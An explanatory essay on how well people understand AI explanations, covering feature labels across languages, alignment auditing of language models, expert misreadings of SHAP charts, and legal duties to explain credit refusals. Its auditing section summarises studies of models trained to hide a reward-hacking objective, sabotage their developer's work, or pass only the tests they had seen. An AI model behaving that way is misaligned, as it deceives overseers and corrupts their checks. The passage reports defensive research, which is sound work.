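In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared how people use 1,010 common words in 41 languages and found larger differences. For each word, they identified the words that people use in the most similar contexts and checked whether the translations were equally close in a second language. In English, for example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" and "delicate", but the French *beau* is much less close to the French equivalents. An alignment of 1 would mean that the patterns in the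 two languages matched perfectly.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37 and "feather" 0.12. Even two collections of English text aligned at only 0.53 on average when Thompson and colleagues compared them, so low scores between languages don't necessarily show a large difference in meaning. The scores also correlated only modestly (0.33) with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations were. Still, the results suggest that a label like "family members" would carry over to other languages more reliably than a label for an action or a tool.

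The evidence conflicts on whether concrete labels are safer than abstract ones. Thompson and colleagues found no clear relationship between concreteness and alignment, but Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings varied less across 35 languages. Emotion labels clearly call for caution, since *Beyond English* cites research in which words for anger were closer to envy in one family of languages and closer to pride in another. A reader who relied on a translated "anger" label might expect the feature to respond to the wrong texts.

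### Explanations in the reader's own language

The closest research concerns explanations that a language model writes for its own answers. In *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), two models classified texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models copied out the words that supposedly supported each answer, then explained the answer in either English or the language of the text. The researchers hid the copied words and checked whether the model's answer changed, since a change would mean the words had probably mattered.

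One of the models judged whether one Hindi sentence followed from another and copied words to explain each answer. Hiding those words changed 71.9% of its answers when it had explained them in Hindi but only 46.1% when it had explained them in English, although its answers were about equally accurate either way. In Bengali, the words it copied when explaining in English overlapped more with the words people had considered important. English explanations could therefore look more convincing while being less accurate about what had determined the answer.

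The human evidence in this comparison came from people who explained or marked the English versions of the texts. Banerjee and colleagues then machine-translated both the texts and the evidence. The evidence is therefore less multilingual than it appears, and Hindi or Bengali speakers might have chosen different words. The experiment also did not compare how well readers of different languages understood the explanations.

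A test of feature labels would have to separate the reader's understanding from the feature's own failures. Suppose a Serbian reader understands the label "Olympic athletes" perfectly and predicts that the feature will be active on 100 Cyrillic sentences about them. If the feature is inactive on 35 of those sentences, the reader scores 65%. An American who makes the same predictions about the English versions scores 93% if the feature is inactive on seven. Researchers who compared these scores might conclude that the Serbian reader had misunderstood the label.

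They could avoid this by giving Serbian speakers the same Serbian sentences and randomly varying only the label. One group would see the English label, another a translation, and the third a label that a Serbian speaker wrote after reading Serbian examples. Translating labels carries the same risks as translating questionnaires, so the third group would show whether writing new ones is worth the effort. All three groups would face the same misses, so any reliable difference in their scores would come from the labels.

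## Auditors who rely on interpretability tools

Auditors are among the people most likely to act on a feature label. An audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, by someone who then reports the findings. Many audits do not examine the model's internals. The template for the *AI Data Protection Audit Report* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes reviewing policies, interviewing staff and inspecting records. An alignment audit examines the model itself. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* defines it as a systematic investigation of tendencies such as flattering users or pursuing a hidden goal.

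Auditors usually treat an explanation as a lead. In one of Anthropic's examples, an interpretability tool suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often. The auditor, an AI agent, treated this as a hypothesis and confirmed it by questioning the model. An audit ends with a report to someone else, perhaps a regulator, a company's board or the public.

Both the auditor and the reader of the audit report depend on the explanation. The auditor reads it directly, but the reader normally sees only the auditor's interpretation and is unlikely to notice if the auditor misread a label.

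### Games with a planted answer

In a real audit, nobody knows what flaws the model has, so nobody can say how much the auditor missed. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and auditors try to find it without being told what it is.

The best-known game with human auditors comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams of researchers investigated a model that aimed to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and had learned to hide this aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the aim.

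That is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Teams also differ in skill, so four results are too few to show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Repeating the game is difficult because people who have learned the answer can't play again, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for reliable statistics.

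Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. Anthropic warns against assuming that tools that help AI agents would also help people. The agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their results.

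### What AI auditors learned from the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right.

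With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and did not examine the model's internals. Labelled features from a sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on average but helped in particular cases. On one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with the features. Several other tools did better still, with up to 15 successes.

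Some failures occurred after the tool had produced a good lead. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests it had seen. The autoencoder found a relevant feature, labelled as concerning the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor can understand an accurate label and still not know what to test next.

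*AuditBench* measures Claude Haiku 4.5's understanding of the tools, as judged by another language model. A stronger agent might use the same labels better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve. The scoring is also more lenient than a real audit, because every model had a hidden behavior and the agent had ten guesses, nine of which could be wrong without penalty.

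Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested stronger AI readers on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers it wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. The misleading names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", evidently caused the error, since it appeared in only one of 30 answers when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

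The researchers collected many such cases and turned them into a test of counterfactual simulation. An AI reader saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some readers could also consult one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, let a reader choose up to 32 places in the text and see the labels of the 15 most active features at each.

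None of the tools improved the predictions of the main reader, Claude Opus 4.8, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The readers used the tools' output, and it sometimes gave them a useful fact, but these gains were offset by cases where it misled them or left out what mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the model's behaviour. This may also be why the tools had done better in auditing games. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can spot it without knowing what caused it.

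The result applies to reading labels, not to experimenting with features. The researchers ruled out such experiments because they would have come too close to giving away the answer. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, checked their interpretations of features by removing those features from a classifier.

People can still catch problems that the agents miss. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, an Anthropic researcher had two hours to judge five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. An AI agent had already tested the models in about 2,100 conversations and written summaries. The researcher classified all five correctly. The agent's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because they obscured clear evidence in individual conversations. The researcher found the other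 two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Someone given only the summaries would have had no good reason to suspect two of the saboteurs. The game had one human auditor, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, so it shows that an experienced insider can do this, but not how often auditors in general would. Almost all the evidence from auditing games so far comes from Anthropic's researchers and fellows.

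### How experts misread explanations

The games test whether auditors reach the right answer. Older experiments looked more closely at how trained people read an explanation, and many of those people read it badly.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP charts and others charts from a simpler model that shows each factor's effect directly. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence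 in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the names of the factors rearranged, so that the least important factors appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

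Two participants who saw the same type of unaltered SHAP chart reacted differently to marital status, one of the strongest factors. One asked, "Should we approve loans to married people and not single people?" The other thought the model was right to expect widowed people to earn more, since they were more likely to inherit, and saw little sign of gender or ethnic bias. Both could see from the chart that marital status mattered, but only the first treated it as a reason to investigate.

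People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But one participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months worried about the spike in the late thirties. A follow-up with ten practitioners, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), had more positive results. Most used a different tool successfully, despite struggling with some of the statistics behind it. The researchers concluded that even experienced users need good tutorials.

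An auditor also has to find problems that nobody has pointed out. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied models that rely on an irrelevant clue. For instance, a model might diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray if most patients from that hospital had arthritis. It would look accurate in testing but fail elsewhere.

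In one study, researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Participants saw one of three types of explanation or none, and the researchers warned only some of them that the model might rely on an irrelevant clue. Without the warning, no type of explanation helped people detect the problem. With the warning, only one type helped, and only for clues visible in the image. It measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user names, so the user has to suspect the right concept first.

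Only about half of the participants had ever trained a model, so not all were experts. But the researchers also compared the explanations by computer, without human judgement, and reached a similar conclusion. Some explanations pointed to an irrelevant clue when the model did not use it. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reported that some methods may be able to reveal unknown clues. Its evidence was a computed score, so it does not show whether a person would notice them.

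Someone also has to know that the clue is irrelevant. The 2024 review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* stresses that this is difficult without knowledge of the subject. It describes a project in which radiologists looked at highlighted lung images to judge whether a model was relying on features such as arrows, image borders and left and right markers. A machine learning engineer could look at the same highlights and not realise which were unrelated to disease.

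In a more recent study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with or without explanations. The study compared eight ways of calculating the weights in a SHAP-style chart. None made the reviewers more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Formal properties, such as concentrating the weight on a few factors, were also poor predictors of which explanations people found clear. The reviewers were judging cases and not auditing the model, but extra confidence without extra accuracy would be just as dangerous in an auditor.

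### Searching a lending model by label

Suppose a British bank uses a language model to read loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether the model discriminates. It has too many features to inspect one by one, so she searches their labels for words like "women", "disability" and "Asian".

The last search returns a feature labelled "Asian surnames". A language model wrote this label after reading texts that contained Nguyen, Kim and Chen, and it suits an American reader. But in Britain "Asian" usually refers to people whose families came from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, so the auditor assumes that the feature covers names like Khan and Hussain. She runs an automatic test on the 200 applications that activate the feature, and switching the feature off changes only one decision. She reports finding no evidence of discrimination against applicants with Asian surnames.

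The British regulator who reads her report understands "Asian" as she does, so the report seems clear to both of them. Both are wrong, because the names they had in mind activate a different feature, labelled "Muslim names", which she never tested. A second British auditor might well make the same mistake.

Professions can differ in the same way. A specialist in American lending takes "redlining" to mean refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race, while a contract lawyer takes it to mean marking changes in a draft. If a feature labelled "redlining" responds to edited contracts, the lending specialist will waste an afternoon investigating it. This mistake is much less serious than the one about surnames, because testing the feature will reveal it, whereas nobody rechecks a feature that an auditor has wrongly ruled out.

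Searching by label also misses discrimination that works through a proxy. A feature labelled "addresses in west Belfast" doesn't mention religion, and an auditor from Brazil might not know, as one from Northern Ireland would, that most people there are Catholic. The feature also may not activate at all for customers who apply in another language, as Karne found with Serbian text.

The auditor could avoid most of these problems by reading the texts behind each label and then testing the whole model. She could take 1,000 applications, change only the surname, and count the approvals for each name. If the bank's model approves 600 applicants called Smith, 598 called Chen and 520 called Khan, she has found the problem without relying on anyone's definition of "Asian". She also has direct evidence that the name changes the decision, which an active feature alone would not give her.

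The auditor still has to think of trying Khan. Labels can suggest things she hadn't considered, so they are more useful as a source of ideas than as a reason to stop looking.

### Who has to understand the evidence

One view is that only the auditor needs to understand the explanations. Investors rely on audited accounts without checking the ledgers, and an auditor's skill can be tested. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, a trade article, similarly argues that auditors can already assess an opaque lending system effectively with a structured, risk-based approach.

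Auditing games make this view more convincing because they check auditors against a known answer. But a good test of skill would have to include harmless models, as Treutlein and colleagues did, since an auditor who flags every model as harmful will never miss a harmful one. We also can't infer from the success of three teams of AI researchers how well a British bank examiner would do with the same labels. Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that a certificate based on years of experience would be a poor substitute for a test of skill.

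The opposing view is that an audit holds a company to account only if outsiders can question the finding. An applicant called Khan could have corrected the auditor in a minute by asking whether "Asian" included him, even without knowing what a sparse autoencoder is. More training in interpretability might not have helped the auditor, because she didn't know what the label's author meant by "Asian".

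Audit standards give more detail about who relies on a report than about who must be able to follow its evidence. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes the roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. They include the practitioner, who carries out the audit, and the "intended users", who rely on the report. ForHumanity (2021), an organisation that drafts audit rules for AI, notes that the intended users are often the public or society at large. If so, the intended users of the bank's audit include its loan applicants. But people can rely on a report they don't understand, as most of us do when we take a lift.

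Other documents give affected people a role but do not have them judge the evidence. The EDPB's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), from a programme of the EU's data protection board, includes checks on whether end users took part in designing a system and whether the people it affects can seek a remedy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for audit reports, based on practice in accounting. Its developers tried their audit process on two systems, one of which a public agency uses to allocate housing, and then interviewed experts to validate the process. The experts' approval is good evidence that auditors could use the process, but it does not show whether someone waiting for a home could follow the report.

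In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Lange and colleagues found no agreed procedures, or even agreed terms, for compliance audits. There is therefore still room to decide what an audit report should contain.

The two views conflict less if readers of the audit report don't need to understand the explanations. Features and their labels can stay in the auditor's working papers, where another specialist can check them. The report can give the result of the surname test, which a regulator or an applicant can follow and dispute. This won't work for every audit, because there may be no simple experiment to settle some questions, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test. The public would have to trust the specialists on those questions, so the argument for testing the specialists' skill is strongest there.

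Researchers can also measure whether readers understand a report. They could give the auditor's report to bank regulators, loan applicants and data scientists, and ask each group whether its conclusion covers an applicant called Khan. The right answer would be "You can't tell from the report", and the people who gave it would know what to ask the auditor next.

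## Laws that require an explanation people can understand

In the EU, a customer whose bank refuses her a loan can herself demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, and the bank must make it intelligible to her. US credit law and South Korea's AI law contain similar duties. The laws differ over who has to understand the explanation and how well, and they mostly let companies decide whether to check that people understand it.

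### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case concerns a customer in Austria, known in the court records as CK. A mobile operator refused her a phone contract for €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had given her only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

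In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the information the agency had given CK did not enable her to understand how it had made its prediction. There were also clear signs that the information was wrong, because it suggested that her credit was very good. The agency provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

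CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

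The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation that CK, the person the decision was about, could follow herself.

The word "meaningful" in the GDPR has slightly different senses across the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information and the Romanian version for relevant information, while the Spanish and Polish versions emphasise the information's importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary, but someone translating a questionnaire would have to choose between them.

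The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, even if the system is complex. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left that decision to the Vienna court.

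The Court also said that a person has this right so that she can give her view of the decision and contest it, which helps to settle how well she has to understand the explanation. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press office said the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Checking whether she can do this is closer to testing task performance than to asking for a satisfaction rating. A customer who finds a letter perfectly clear but can't tell from it that the agency used someone else's debts has not received the explanation the Court described.

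Specialists can still do some of the checking. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. An authority that inspects the formula learns whether the explanation is true, but it would still have to find out whether CK could follow it.

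This right covers decisions a computer makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score counts as such a decision when the lender relies heavily on it. A lender whose staff genuinely weigh each application may fall outside the rule.

### The average member of the audience

The judgment refers throughout to "the data subject", meaning the particular person whose data the company processed. European regulators had already used a more general standard. In its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, interpreted "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information.

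A company is supposed to know its audience. For example, the Working Party said that a company collecting data from working professionals can assume a higher level of understanding than one collecting data from children. It also advised companies to take account of customers with disabilities or difficulty accessing information, if they know they have such customers. So the average applies within an audience, and a company may have several audiences.

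The Working Party's advice on language also depends on whom the company is trying to reach. A company that targets speakers of another language should provide a translation they don't have to decipher. A Viennese lender that advertises in Serbian should therefore explain its refusals in Serbian. If it advertises only in German, a Serbian-speaking applicant has no clear claim to a translation, even if thousands of the lender's customers speak Serbian.

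Testing is optional. Companies that are unsure whether people will understand their explanations can use panels of users, readability tests, or discussions with consumer groups and regulators. This leaves out companies that are wrongly certain, whose explanations probably need testing most. The data scientists who misread SHAP charts were quite confident, and the engineers who write a lender's explanations could easily feel the same about their own work.

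A readability test is also a poor substitute for a panel of users. Most readability formulas measure the length of words and sentences, so an explanation such as "You scored 26. You needed 30." would rate as very readable, even though a reader who understood every word would still not know what to contest.

The GDPR gives companies some reason to test their explanations on users. They must be able to demonstrate that they process data transparently, and the Working Party considered the comprehensibility of the information as important as its content. A company with good results from a user panel would have useful evidence if a customer complained.

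EU consumer law has a longer history of using the average reader as a standard. In a 1998 case about the labelling of eggs, the Court of Justice asked how an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would understand a statement. National judges can normally decide this without a survey, although the Court allowed them to order one in difficult cases. The standard describes how people ought to read and isn't based on data about how they actually read. A lender's typical customer may skim a refusal letter, or read German as a third language, and so fall short of it.

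### Three kinds of reader in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires explanations for different readers. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 is about deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as banks. The provider that develops the system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions they can understand. According to the Act's preamble, these instructions should suit the knowledge the provider can expect deployers to have and be in a language they easily understand.

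Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much. An explanation could help with one of these aims and harm another. In the experiment with fraud analysts, for instance, explanations made reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

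Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide it, using what the system's provider supplied under Article 13. A bank that bought its credit model from another company may therefore have to explain a model it understands only through a manual.

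Article 86 of the AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR because it also covers decisions in which a person used the AI's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. Its wording resembles the GDPR's, but the AI Act does not mention an average reader, and Article 86 does not specify a language.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that a recent amendment did not change this date. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. These uses include credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Lenders and their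 suppliers therefore do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter, and the Parliament and Council neither changed nor postponed it, so people have formally had this right since August. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a credit model as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not apply until December 2027.

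The Act also exempts older systems. If a provider put a system on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act will apply to its operators only if someone significantly changes the system's design after that date. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The rules take effect in December 2027, so every credit model in use in December 2026 counts as an older system. On a literal reading, an applicant who is refused credit cannot yet use Article 86 against her bank, and she may have to wait years if the bank doesn't significantly change its model.

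A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the list of high-risk uses is already in the Act and legislators could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. No court appears to have settled the question, and until one does, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

Providers and deployers of AI already have a duty concerning their employees' understanding of it. They previously had to ensure that employees had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A bank can now comply by providing suitable training, even if its loan officers can't explain a refusal afterwards.

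The GDPR has not changed yet. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations must wait for the European Parliament to agree on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which Rudl expects to happen in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

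An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article on automated decisions, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights campaign group. The proposals could still affect people like CK, whose case rested on the right of access to personal data. In a separate paper, EDRi (2026) criticises the Commission's plan to let companies refuse some access requests or charge for them.

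### Credit refusals in the US and South Korea

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It can't simply say she fell short of the required score or its internal standards. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the view that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The Court of Justice took a similar view of complex algorithms three years later.

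The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. The Court of Justice would probably require more, since the applicant can't tell from those three words what would have changed the result. But US lenders have to send a notice after every refusal, whereas CK had to ask for her explanation and then spend years in court.

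Regulation B allows lenders to write the notice in another language if they provide it in English on request, but it does not require them to translate it. A Spanish-speaking applicant in Texas may therefore receive an English notice that she cannot read, even though it complies with the regulation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that screen loan applications. People affected by an AI system should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind its result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. Operators of high-impact systems must also prepare a plan for providing explanations. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so the duty to explain has had little force in 2026.

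A Korean lender could use the phrase "technically and reasonably possible" to argue that its model is too complex to explain any further. Under European law, the same argument would conflict with the Court of Justice's position. South Korea's privacy law separately gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, so the AI Basic Act is not a refused applicant's only option.

| Law | Who must understand | How well | Language | Position in December 2026 |
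|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The person affected; in the guidelines, an average member of the audience | Well enough to contest the decision | Translation if the company targets speakers of the language | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Well enough to interpret and use the output | One that the expected deployers easily understand | From December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseers | Well enough to interpret the output correctly and overrule it | Not specified | From December 2027 for credit |
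| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | "Clear and meaningful" explanation | Not specified | Formally applies, but probably not to existing credit models |
| US Regulation B | The refused applicant | Not specified, but the reasons must be specific | Any, if English is available on request | Applies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The person affected | "Clear and meaningful" explanation, where possible | Not specified | Applies, with a grace period for fines |

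None of these provisions requires a company to test an explanation on the people who will read it.

### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's score from her monthly income, her monthly repayments on other loans, and the number of payments she made late in the past year:

Score = 14 + 0.02 × income − 0.04 × repayments − 6 × late payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 30. One applicant earns €2,100, repays €450 and has two late payments. Her score is 14 + 42 − 18 − 12 = 26, so the bank refuses her.

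The bank could send her the complete formula. Anyone comfortable with algebra could work out from it what would have changed the answer, but many applicants could not use it to contest the decision. A lender might argue that this formula is acceptable because it is simple, whereas the one the Court of Justice rejected was "complex". A real model, however, may have hundreds of terms.

The bank could instead rank the factors that counted against her, as a US lender would. It then has to decide whom to compare her with. The commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants. It also accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the minimum. In this example, the two give quite different answers:

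| | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Income | 42 | 52 | 40 |
| Repayments | −18 | −12 | −12 |
| Late payments | −12 | −3 | −12 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 30 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost ten points on income, nine on late payments and six on repayments, so the letter would list income first. Compared with applicants who just passed, she gained two points on income, lost none on late payments and lost six on repayments, so the letter would mention only repayments. Both letters would be accurate and equally easy to read, but she would probably draw opposite conclusions from them about whether her income was a problem.

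A third letter could read, "With a monthly income of €2,300 instead of €2,100, the answer would have been yes." The extra €200 would add four points and bring her to exactly 30. The Court thought this kind of explanation might suffice, and it is the easiest of the three to act on.

The letter about income can still leave out the most important fact. One of her two late payments might belong to a neighbour with the same name. Without it, she would have scored 32 and received the loan, but the letter does not mention late payments, so she has no reason to object. It therefore falls short of the Court's requirement that she be able to understand which of her data the bank used.

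The bank could fix this by listing all three factors and the value of each that would have reversed the decision: an income of €2,300, repayments of €350, or one late payment instead of two.

| Explanation | Concise and intelligible | Shows which data the bank used | Shows what would have changed the result | Would alert her to the wrong late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Not for most people | Yes | Only if she can solve it | Possibly |
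| Factors ranked against all applicants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Factors ranked against those who just passed | Yes | Repayments only | No | No |
| Change in income | Yes | Income only | For income | No |
| Change in each factor | Probably | Yes | Yes, one factor at a time | Yes |

In theory, the list of changes fits the Court's criteria best. It works because the bank uses only three factors. If it used 300, the bank would have to choose which changes to mention, and it would have little incentive to choose the ones that are easiest to dispute.

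The entries under "concise and intelligible" are guesses, and a company would need evidence from readers to replace them. It could show each version to people it had recently refused and ask them questions that have right answers, such as "Which facts about you did the bank use?", "One of the late payments isn't yours, so is it worth complaining?" and "If your income rises to €2,300 next month, will the bank approve you?" The right answer to the last question is "I can't tell", because other information or the bank's rules may have changed by then.

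Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that people will understand these explanations. People who saw a chart of weighted factors often missed what it couldn't show, and a "what if?" explanation mostly did not help German managers interpret an AI's ranking. Those managers were reading a dashboard about other people's job applications, though, and an applicant reading about her own loan may pay closer attention. No published study appears to have tested whether people could use the explanations that companies sent them under these laws. The format the Court suggested may well be good, but the judges chose it without evidence from readers.

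### What the average leaves out

Regulators have good reasons to use an average reader as the standard. A lender has to write its letters before it knows who will receive them. If the law required every applicant to understand the letter, every letter would fail, and lenders might remove everything difficult, including facts that an applicant could dispute. A common standard also lets companies in 27 countries plan ahead. A company that starts testing separate groups has no obvious place to stop, since it could divide its customers by age, schooling and first language, then by every combination of the three.

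A good average can hide a group in which most people don't understand the explanation. In an invented example, 85% of a bank's applicants are fluent in the language of its explanations. Of these fluent applicants, 80% can use the explanation they get, compared with only 30% of the other applicants. The average is 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 30% = 72.5%, which would pass a test with a threshold of 70%.

Even that average covers the wrong people, because only refused applicants read the explanation. If the bank refuses 20% of the fluent readers and 40% of the others, then out of every 100 applicants it refuses 17 fluent readers and six others. The others make up 26% of this audience instead of 15%, and the average falls to 67%. The bank would therefore fail a test on the people who receive its letters, even though it would pass one on all applicants. Testing fluent, well-educated crowd workers would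 produce an even higher average than testing all applicants.

The bank does not need a very large study to find the weaker group. To estimate a share of about 30% to within ten percentage points, it would need about 81 people from that group. A random sample of refused applicants would need about 310 people to include that many, so recruiting from the group directly would be cheaper.

Under EU consumer law, when a sales practice is likely to affect a clearly identifiable group of vulnerable people in particular, and the trader could have foreseen this, courts judge it from the perspective of the average member of that group. The same approach would suit AI explanations. A lender that knows many of its refused applicants read German as a second language could test its explanations on them separately, without testing every combination of age and schooling.

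This seems acceptable, because the alternative is to wait for a complaint. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that CK's explanation was inadequate and the judgment in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract. The people who understand an explanation least are also poorly placed to complain about it, so a regulator that relies on complaints will hear mostly from those who understood.

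To run separate tests, the bank has to know its readers' first language and schooling, but data protection law discourages it from collecting such details about every applicant. It could instead ask volunteers on a test panel for these details, as long as it recruits them from the people it refuses.
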